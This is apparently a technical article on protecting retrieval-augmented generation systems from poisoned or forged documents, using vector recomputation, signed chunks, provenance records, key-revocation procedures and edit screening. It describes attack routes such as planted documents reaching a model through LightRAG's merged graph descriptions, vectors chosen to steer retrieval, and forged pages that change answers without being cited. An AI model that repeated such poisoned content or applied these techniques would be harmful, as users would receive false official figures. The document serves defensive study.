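Once the researchers had set how close to a boundary counts as ambiguous, the method accepted every genuine vector in the samples on three types of computer. It also detected all 60 altered documents from the attack on the compressed index. Strong compression makes an angle check worthless but suits this method well, because rounding differences are less likely to move a value into another range when the ranges are wide.

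The verifier compares the stored codes with its own so that the operator can find out if a publisher or a database user has tampered with the index, reject the pack, and investigate. If the verifier skipped the comparison and overwrote the stored codes with its own, the search results would be the same, but nobody would find out about the tampering.

The check slows the device because it has to compute vectors. When the Raspberry Pi checked eight passages per second while the language model was answering, the model's speed fell by 23% to 31%, from 5.1 tokens per second to between 3.5 and 4.0. The longest pauses between tokens became two to nearly three times as long. At that rate, checking the 1,745 passages would take about three and a half minutes, so the device should do it when nobody is waiting for an answer. A laptop computed vectors for all 57,638 financial documents in under five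 minutes, which suggests that an operator with a server could run the check every night.

The method needs a codebook from someone other than the party being checked, since a dishonest publisher could otherwise tamper with the codebook instead of the codes. It also doesn't cover the graph links that many databases add between similar vectors to speed up search, because the verifier cannot derive those links from the text alone. The researchers tested only indexes without such links, using English text and two embedding models.

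### Signing the vectors

*VectorSmuggle* proposes a different protection called VectorPin. Its author, Jascha Wanger, designed it after showing that an insider could hide stolen data in vectors through small changes that barely affected searches. When the embedding model produces a vector, VectorPin signs a record of the vector's hash, the source text's hash and the model's name. A later check can distinguish between a changed vector, changed text, a different model and an unknown signing key.

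VectorPin hashes the stored vector and compares the result with the hash recorded at signing, so it detects even the smallest change without needing a tolerance or running the embedding model again. But it detects only changes made after signing. If a publisher signs a harmless passage with a vector chosen to steer retrieval, the passage and the vector both match their signed hashes, and VectorPin reports no problem. Wanger acknowledges this limit and recommends separate controls on the steps before signing.

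The basic record does not include the chunk's place in the database. Somebody could copy an old leaflet's chunk, vector and record over the new ones, and the set would still pass verification. Operators should use VectorPin's optional signed fields, which identify the database entry and the collection. To catch a copy from an earlier edition, they also need to include the edition in the signed data, because the same entry might hold $15,000 one year and $16,000 the next.

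| What went wrong | Signed chunk hash | VectorPin | Recomputing the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edited a chunk in the database | Detects it | Detects it if the check includes the text | Misses it if the vector was updated to match |
| Someone changed a vector after signing | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it, or makes the stored vector irrelevant |
| The signer chose a vector that does not fit the text | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it, or makes the stored vector irrelevant |
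| The signer signed false text | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The last column assumes the verifier discards the publisher's vectors or compares codes. A loose angle check would miss many altered vectors. It would also miss many edits to the text, because changing a figure barely moves the vector, as Patil found. Chunk hashes are therefore still necessary when an operator recomputes vectors.

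If an operator computes its own vectors and lets nobody else write to the database, VectorPin adds little beyond a way to detect intruders. It is more useful when one team computes the vectors and another runs the database.

### Poison that arrived through a graph

Some RAG systems create new text from their documents and retrieve that text too. LightRAG, an open-source system, uses a language model to pick out things such as "escape stair" from every chunk, along with the relationships between them. The model writes a short description of each thing and relationship, and LightRAG stores the descriptions in a graph. If several documents mention escape stairs, LightRAG merges their descriptions of escape stairs into one. When a user asks a question, the model answering it receives descriptions as well as chunks.

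The hash-list filter in the LightRAG thesis checked whole documents, not individual chunks. Chunks from an approved document received a trust score of 2, while all others received −1 and ranked too low to reach the model.

In one test with 360 planted documents, the candidates included about 55 planted chunks per question, but none of the 2,876 chunks that reached the model came from a planted document. In the main comparison, the attack success rate fell from 15.7% to 2.3%, and the share of targeted questions answered correctly rose from 42% to 86%.

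The remaining attacks succeeded without a planted chunk. For two of these questions, the thesis recorded everything the model received, three times each. All six times, the false claim appeared in the graph's descriptions but not in the chunks. LightRAG had read the planted documents when it built the graph, and the filter did not examine the merged descriptions, which carried no record of their source documents.

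A second experiment measured what happens to a genuine new amendment, which the filter cannot distinguish from a planted document. The experiment used a 2026 amendment to the fire safety rules and 20 questions that depended on it.

| Amendment | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Not in the system | 3 of 20 |
| In the system but not on the approved list | 17 of 20 |
| In the system and on the approved list | 16 of 20 |

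Because the amendment had been left off the list, the filter blocked its chunks even though it was genuine. The mistake seemed harmless at first because the amendment's wording still reached the model through a gap in the filter, by the same route as the poison. For 14 of the 16 questions where the thesis could trace the wording, it appeared in the graph's descriptions, and it never appeared in the chunks.

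Applying the list before LightRAG builds the graph, as the thesis recommends, closes that gap. This keeps out planted text, but it also keeps out an unlisted amendment. Judging by the first row of the table, which is the better guide here, the system might answer only 3 of the 20 questions correctly until somebody approves the amendment. A regulator's signature could shorten the delay, because the software could approve a signed amendment on arrival.

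The same problem can occur wherever a system generates text from its documents, including summaries and translations. Each generated passage should carry the hashes of all the chunks it came from. If LightRAG merged the agency's leaflet with a forged page into one description of the filing threshold, the software could use the hashes to detect that one source was unsigned. The safest rule is to give merged text the trust level of its least trusted source. In a mixed corpus, this would downgrade many useful descriptions, so an operator may prefer to build one graph from signed documents and another from the rest.

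The thesis tested one system, with a clean corpus of only two long documents, and recorded the full prompt for only a few questions. It shows that the route exists but not how often an attacker could use it.

### From the chunk to the answer

Users see only the answer and not the chunks behind it. Proof-Carrying Answers, a protocol Shukla and Joshi presented in 2025, extends the record to the answer. Xu and colleagues list it among the four defences that begin with the corpus, and describe it as tying cryptographic provenance to the whole path from evidence to answer.

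Mindstone's *Proof-Carrying Answers (PCA)*, the transcript of a talk, describes a protocol that gives each segment of a document, roughly a paragraph, a cryptographic code before it enters the index. The answer carries references back to those segments, and the system can decline to answer if a segment has changed. The speaker acknowledges that the method detects only tampering after the system records the codes. The speaker hopes it will stop 58% to 60% of attacks but describes no test behind that estimate.

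In the tax service, such an answer could contain the sentence about $15,000, chunk 3, the three hashes that link the chunk to the signed root, and the agency's signature on the original leaflet. A user's software could check all of this without access to the database. *Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) proposes a similar package for regulated industries, with a signed record of the cited evidence and a portable receipt that an auditor can verify. Le Ray presents it as a design for later evaluation.

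These records show that the cited chunk is genuine, but not that the search should have returned it. *zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem for customers who rent a retrieval service and cannot see its vectors. The service supplies a mathematical proof that its results match an agreed search method, without revealing the vectors, so it cannot quietly substitute other results. The proof covers only how the service ran the search, so it would not reveal a vector that somebody had chosen beforehand to steer retrieval.

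A genuine citation also doesn't show that the model based its answer on the cited chunk. Suppose the prompt contains chunk 3 and a forged page that gives $25,000. The model answers "$25,000" and cites chunk 3. The chunk's hash, the tree and the agency's signature are all valid, but the answer is wrong. *ProvenAI* (2026) points out more generally that every document and citation can be authentic while uncited passages still shape the answer. It recommends combining cryptographic records with tests of how sensitive the answer is to each document.

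One such test is to remove the forged page from the prompt and generate the answer again. If the answer changes from $25,000 to $15,000, the forged page caused the error, even though it wasn't cited. Testing each of five passages this way requires generating five more answers, which is too slow for every question but practical for a sample or a complaint. The software could catch this particular error much faster by looking for the answer's figure in the cited chunk and withholding the answer if the figure is missing. The record should also list every passage in the prompt, including graph descriptions, because an investigator who has only the citations would never find the forged page.

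## Handling stolen keys and signers who publish harmful text

A false leaflet can pass every check on its file, chunks and vectors if an accepted key signed it. This can happen in five ways, and the operator needs to know which one it faces because revocation works well against some and hardly at all against others.

| What went wrong | How it shows | What revocation can do |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copied the agency's private key | Signed documents appear that the agency has no record of publishing | Stops new forgeries and, with trusted timestamps, spares documents from before the theft |
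| A dishonest employee signed a false leaflet | The leaflet is in the agency's records, so only its content gives it away | Ends the employee's access if each employee has a separate key; revoking a shared key also hits colleagues' documents |
| Somebody tricked the signing software | The right system signed at ordinary times, but no editor approved the content | Cancels good and bad documents alike, and achieves little until the agency fixes the software |
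| A certificate authority gave an impostor a certificate in the agency's name | The agency does not recognise the certificate | Cancels the whole certificate from its first day, with no genuine documents lost |
| A hostile company obtained a certificate in its own name | The certificate is accurate, so only the company's documents give it away | Perhaps nothing, since the authority may have no grounds to revoke; the operator has to drop the company from its trust list |

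The operator can distinguish several of these cases by sending the suspect leaflet's hash to the agency, which looks for it in its record of approved publications. If the hash is there, an employee probably approved the leaflet. If it is missing, the agency can use the certificate's serial number to check whether it requested that certificate. A certificate it never requested suggests an impostor, while its own certificate suggests a stolen key or software that was tricked into signing.

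Many verifiers accept signatures made before a revocation took effect, so the certificate authority should revoke an impostor's certificate from the day it was issued. If an agency discovers the certificate in June and the authority revokes it only from June, forgeries signed in April could still pass.

### The camera that signed other cameras' pictures

The best-documented failure of content credentials involved tricking the signing software. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released new software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs with C2PA manifests. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* traces the flaw to the multiple exposure mode, which combines two pictures into one. The mode accepted a picture without credentials from another camera, and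 the Z6 III signed the combined picture as its own. The Content Authenticity Initiative's online verifier accepted the signed picture.

Horshack never broke the cryptography or obtained the key. In 2011, by contrast, the security company ElcomSoft extracted the signing key from a camera that used an earlier Nikon system, and could then sign manipulated images that passed Nikon's own checking software (The Hacker News, *Nikon Image Authentication System Compromised*, 2011). Better key protection would have prevented the 2011 failure but not the 2025 one.

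Later in September 2025, Horshack had the Z6 III sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. By then Nikon had suspended the service. It emailed customers that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces the email, in which Nikon warned that credentials on existing images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Customers' genuine photographs lost their credentials along with Horshack's fakes.

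The revocation had two gaps. Cameras that already held a certificate could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service, which removed the certificate. Verification tools also did not check for revocation by default, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*. When Horshack forced the check, his fakes failed verification. Nikon switched off its verification site for all its cameras, but other sites kept accepting the fakes, as heise online's *Photo news* reports. Adobe's verifier still accepted one when Golaszewski and colleagues tested it in 2026. heise online thinks the damage was minor because few people were using the credentials yet.

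A similar flaw can occur in text. The agency's publishing system might assemble a page from an editor's leaflet, a contractor's translation and an automatic feed of exchange rates. If it signs the page without checking where each part came from, whoever controls the feed can get the tax agency's signature on their own text. PetaPixel suggested that the camera should either reject unsigned pictures in multiple exposures or not sign multiple exposures at all. A publishing system could apply either rule to assembled pages.

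The revocation gap is wider in a RAG system than on a verification website. A website can check the certificate each time somebody submits a picture, but a RAG system checks a document once, when indexing it, and then retrieves its chunks for months. If someone signs a forgery with the agency's key in June and the authority revokes the key in July, the forgery stays in the index unless the operator checks again. With a few hundred accepted signers, the operator can check the status of every certificate each night and withhold all documents signed under a revoked one.

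In other respects, signed text is easier to clean up than signed photographs. Nikon's certificates were in its customers' cameras, whereas an agency usually signs on a few servers that it can switch off in minutes. An agency can also keep a list of everything it has published, which lets it exempt genuine documents from a revocation. Nikon could not do this because it had no list of the genuine photographs its customers had taken.

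### How attackers obtained valid signatures for software

Attackers have had little reason to sign false text because few systems favor signed text. Operating systems and antivirus programs treat signed software with less suspicion, so criminals pay for signatures. The same may happen with text when more systems favor signed documents.

Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that signed malware for other criminals. The group used a Microsoft service that checks a customer's identity and then issues signing certificates that last only 72 hours. From May 2025, Fox Tempest obtained more than a thousand of these certificates, very likely with stolen identities from the United States and Canada. That was enough to keep about eight valid at any time for a year. Customers paid $5,000 to $9,000 to have their malware signed, including fake installers for Microsoft Teams that led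 to ransomware attacks.

Microsoft revoked the certificates, closed hundreds of fraudulent accounts and tightened its checks. The group moved its operation to rented virtual machines in February 2026 and later tried to move its customers to another company's signing service, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026). An operator that accepts any certificate from a reputable authority relies on identity checks like the ones this group repeatedly got past. The price would deter most people who want to spread a false filing threshold, but probably not someone trying to redirect a company's payments.

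*MALET & Katalina* (2026) measured how common signed malware is on macOS. Of 44,804 malicious programs, 3,149 (7.0%) had a signature. Of these, 2,869 used certificates from trusted authorities and 280 used certificates that the attackers had made themselves. At the time of the analysis, the authorities had revoked the certificates behind only 816 of the 2,869 (28.4%). An operator who waits for a certificate authority to revoke a certificate may therefore wait a long time.

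The share of malware with a trusted signature, 6.4%, also suggests how much weaker a signature could become as evidence. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, 0.1% of planted documents had an accepted signature, and a signature cut the odds that a document was planted by a factor of 200. If 6.4% of them had one, the factor would be about three. A short list of named signers should keep the share of planted documents with an accepted signature far below 6.4%, because a stranger's certificate would not count.

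Attackers have also taken over honest signers. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a project can register its automated release system as a "trusted publisher", and the system can attach a signed record of how it built each package. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined security advisories covering 4,229 malicious versions of npm packages. Attackers had published 119 of these versions, across 46 packages, through the project's own trusted publisher.

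In the TanStack attack of May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, as InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports. They got their code into the project's release system without stealing a maintainer's npm password or token, and that system published the packages with valid provenance records. The SANS Internet Storm Center calls this attack the first documented case of npm malware shipped with such records at Level 3 of the SLSA scale. The records correctly identified the system that built the packages, just as the Z6 III's signature correctly identified the camera.

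### Cleaning a corpus after a key theft

When the tax agency reports a stolen key, the operator has to remove the forgeries without losing the agency's genuine documents. The work goes in this order:

1. Block the key in the operator's own software at once, while the agency asks the certificate authority to revoke it.
2. List every document and chunk that the key signed, along with any summaries, translations or graph descriptions made from them, and hold them all back from retrieval.
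3. Use trusted timestamps to separate documents that existed before the theft from those that may not have.
4. Have the agency compare the uncertain documents with its publication record.
5. Delete the forged chunks with their vectors and any cached answers that used them.
6. Rebuild merged descriptions from the genuine documents, and index those documents again under the agency's new signature where they need one.
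7. Review the answers that the system gave while the forgeries were in the index.

In an invented case, the agency discovers the theft on 17 June. Its server logs show that an intruder could have copied the key as early as 3 June. The operator's records list 240 documents signed with that key, split into 1,920 chunks.

| Evidence of date | Documents | Chunks | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted timestamp before 3 June | 180 | 1,440 | Return to the index |
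| No timestamp, but an intake record from before 3 June | 30 | 240 | Return to the index |
| Trusted timestamp of 3 June or later | 24 | 192 | Hold for the agency |
| No timestamp, and no intake record from before 3 June | 6 | 48 | Hold for the agency |

The operator's own signed intake records help here because a file that arrived in March cannot be the work of somebody who stole the key in June. With both kinds of date, the operator has to hold only 30 documents until the agency has checked them, instead of the 240 it would have to hold with neither.

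The agency compares the hashes of those 30 documents with its publication record, finds 25 matches, and signs the matching documents again with a new key. The other five are forgeries, so the operator deletes their 40 chunks. The corpus keeps 235 of the 240 documents, and most of them are back in service within hours.

The cut-off has to be the earliest date the thief could have had the key, not the date of the first known forgery. If the agency had found a forgery from 9 June and used that date, a forgery the thief signed on 5 June would have gone back into the index. An earlier cut-off only adds a few genuine documents to those the agency must check.

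C2PA timestamps can be replaced, but this does limited harm here because a replacement can only make a document look newer, so a thief cannot pass off a June forgery as a March document. Somebody could give a genuine March document a June timestamp, but the agency would then find the document in its record.

The last step is to check the answers users have already received. The first forged chunk entered the index on 6 June, and the operator held it back on 17 June. At 2,000 questions a month, the service answered about 800 in those 12 days. Suppose the log shows forged chunks in the prompts for 48 of them. Staff remove the forged chunks, generate the 48 answers again and find that 31 change in substance. The operator can contact those users if it knows who they are, or otherwise put a correction on the service's front page. These steps are possible only if the log holds the prompts as well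 as the answers.

Other failures need changes to the procedure. If an impostor got a certificate in the agency's name, the operator can delete everything signed under it without sorting by date. If an employee approved false leaflets, the leaflets are in the publication record with matching hashes, so someone has to read everything that employee signed. If the software was at fault, the agency should compare documents with its editors' approvals rather than the software's log, which lists the fakes as normal publications.

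### A signed record for every passage

The clean-up depends on finding every affected chunk. Kapelinski and Kreutz's *RAGtrap* (2026) presents a system for this. When a chunk enters the corpus, RAGtrap stores a signed record of its hash, web address, arrival time and source (the party that supplied it). An investigator can use one RAGtrap index to look up a suspicious chunk's source by its hash, and a second to find every chunk from that source for deletion.

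Recording the source of each chunk matters when one document contains text from several parties, like the agency's page with public comments. Kapelinski and Kreutz built 206 such documents, with 672 clean chunks and 618 poisoned ones (three per document). Deleting every document that contained poison removed all 1,290 chunks, 52% of which were clean. Deleting by source removed only the 618 poisoned chunks. When each document had only one poisoned chunk, 77% of the chunks removed by deleting whole documents were clean.

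The result was perfect because the researchers recorded all the injected passages under one attacker identity when they built the documents, which guaranteed that the source index was correct. In a real corpus, the software might record a stranger's comment under the agency's name, and deleting by source would then remove the wrong text or miss the poisoned text.

RAGtrap found a chunk's source in 79 microseconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for RAGForensics, which uses a language model to judge whether each passage is poisoned, and 65 milliseconds for RAGOrigin, which scores passages with a model. RAGtrap's records take 575 bytes each, or 575 MB for a million chunks. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin need no earlier records, so they remain useful for a corpus that nobody documented at intake. They identified 96% and almost 100% of the poisoned passages, respectively.

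The hash lookup fails if the investigator's copy differs from the stored chunk by even one byte. The researchers tested this with 500 poisoned chunks. RAGtrap traced 99% of them when given exact copies. It missed five because the same text had also come from a harmless source, and it gives no answer when two sources match. It traced 69% after the researchers rewrote about 30% of the copies, and 50% after they rewrote half. An operator can mostly avoid this problem by logging the identifier of each retrieved chunk, so that investigators start from the stored text instead of a passage copied from an answer.

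RAGtrap also doesn't detect poisoning, so somebody must first notice a bad answer or learn that a source is compromised. The design assumes that the operator and its signing key can be trusted, so a thief with that key could rewrite the history that the investigation depends on. Kapelinski and Kreutz tested RAGtrap in a computer's memory rather than in a working vector database, and they leave it to the surrounding software to delete cached answers.

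Deleting everything from a source is too broad a response to a stolen key. It would remove all 240 of the agency's documents, and RAGtrap would then refuse new ones from the same source. Operators who adopt the design should add the signing certificate and trusted timestamp to each record so that they can delete by key and date.

### Making one bad signature less harmful

Short-lived keys are a popular defence against theft. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) explains that software developers have often managed long-lived keys badly, so newer systems issue temporary credentials after checking the developer's identity. A thief who copies a key with a 72-hour certificate can use it for at most that long, compared with up to a year for an annual certificate. But the publisher then needs a trusted timestamp on every document, because the certificate will expire long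 before the document goes out of date.

Short certificate lifetimes did not stop Fox Tempest, which requested more certificates, and they would not have helped TanStack, whose own system did the signing. They also do not stop a dishonest employee, who can get a new credential each day.

Requiring several signatures addresses more of the failures. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis use one key to add new passages to a knowledge pack but require signatures from several editors to replace or delete existing ones. If each of three editors has a 2% chance of losing a key in a given year, and the losses are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two of the keys is

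3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

That is about a seventeenth of the risk with a single key. The losses may not be independent, since three editors in one office may use the same laptops and fall for the same fake login page. A second signature stops a dishonest colleague only if the second editor reads the text.

The researchers tested their pack verifier, which combined the editors' rule with version checks, revocation and a log, on 19 updates. It rejected all 12 attacks on the structure of an update. But the editors' rule does not apply to additions, so an attacker with the ordinary key can add a page that gives $25,000, even though they cannot change the leaflet's figure of $15,000. For high-stakes subjects such as filing thresholds, the operator should require the editors' signatures for additions too.

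A public log makes secret signatures harder to use. If the operator accepts only documents whose signatures appear in an append-only log, the agency can watch the log and report any signature it did not make. Certificate logs expose impostors in the same way. But the agency would not notice a dishonest employee's leaflet, because it expects its own staff's signatures to appear there.

A log works best with a waiting period, because the alarm comes too late if the system indexes a forgery within minutes. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks in which somebody used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases of 15 packages. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41. The wait would have worked because many people inspect new releases. A false leaflet might sit unnoticed for months, so a one-day wait helps only if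 the agency checks the log every day. The wait also delays genuine corrections by a day, although the operator could waive it when a second editor signs.

A retrieval system could also refuse an unsigned edition of a leaflet whose earlier editions were signed. The package manager pnpm offers a similar rule, which rejects a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. In the reconstructed attacks, the rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but the attackers had enough access to get 15 of those through by adding evidence. It also blocked installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. A rule for leaflets could similarly block an urgent correction that an agency publishes outside its usual system.

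Watching for a change of signer did no better. Santos-Grueiro could identify the publisher of 21 malicious npm releases, and an alert for new publisher accounts missed all of them because the thieves used accounts that had published before.

Limiting the subjects each signer may cover looks more promising, although it has not been tested comparably. Suppose an operator accepts 300 signers, each with an independent 1% chance of losing a key in a year. If any of them can sign a page about tax, the chance that a thief gets a usable key is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only four signers are accepted on tax, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^4, or about 4%. The limit reduces the harm from all five failures, because a hostile company with a valid certificate would not be accepted as a signer on filing thresholds. The operator has to sort documents by subject, and an automatic classifier could make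 mistakes that an attacker might exploit. A simpler method is to give each subject its own collection and list of permitted signers.

### Screening edits for changed facts

Editors cannot read every update closely, so it would help if software could flag those that quietly change a fact. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried this with a small model trained to judge whether one text contradicts another. They hoped it would give a high contradiction score to passages that changed an existing fact.

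They measured the screen by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful edit scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect screen has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Theirs had 0.18, so it usually ranked the harmless edit as more suspicious. The model relied on shared words, and such a model treats two sentences as agreeing when nearly all their words match, as they do when the $15,000 in the leaflet's sentence is changed to $25,000.

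Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC from 0.18 to 0.82, but the screen would then flag text because it appeared to agree with the corpus. After the planned test failed, the researchers found a more direct version of that idea, which was to look for new passages almost identical to existing ones. This reached an AUROC of 0.998, but an attacker can defeat it by rewriting the whole sentence. The check would catch "You don't need to file if you earn $25,000 or less" because it is so close to the original, but it might miss "Returns are compulsory only for incomes above $25,000".

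The contradiction screen also did poorly in the 19 update tests. It quarantined a harmless addition and mishandled a poisoned one that did not overlap with existing text. The researchers tested only a small model, and a larger one might judge contradictions better.

The near-duplicate signal would also flag the agency's genuine change from $15,000 to $16,000, so a system cannot rely on it alone to reject edits. The system can still send flagged edits to an editor with the old and new sentences side by side. Patil's method of extracting and comparing figures could catch some of the paraphrases, because $25,000 conflicts with $15,000 however the attacker words the rest of the sentence. Neither method would catch a paraphrase that changes a fact without a number, such as who has to file.
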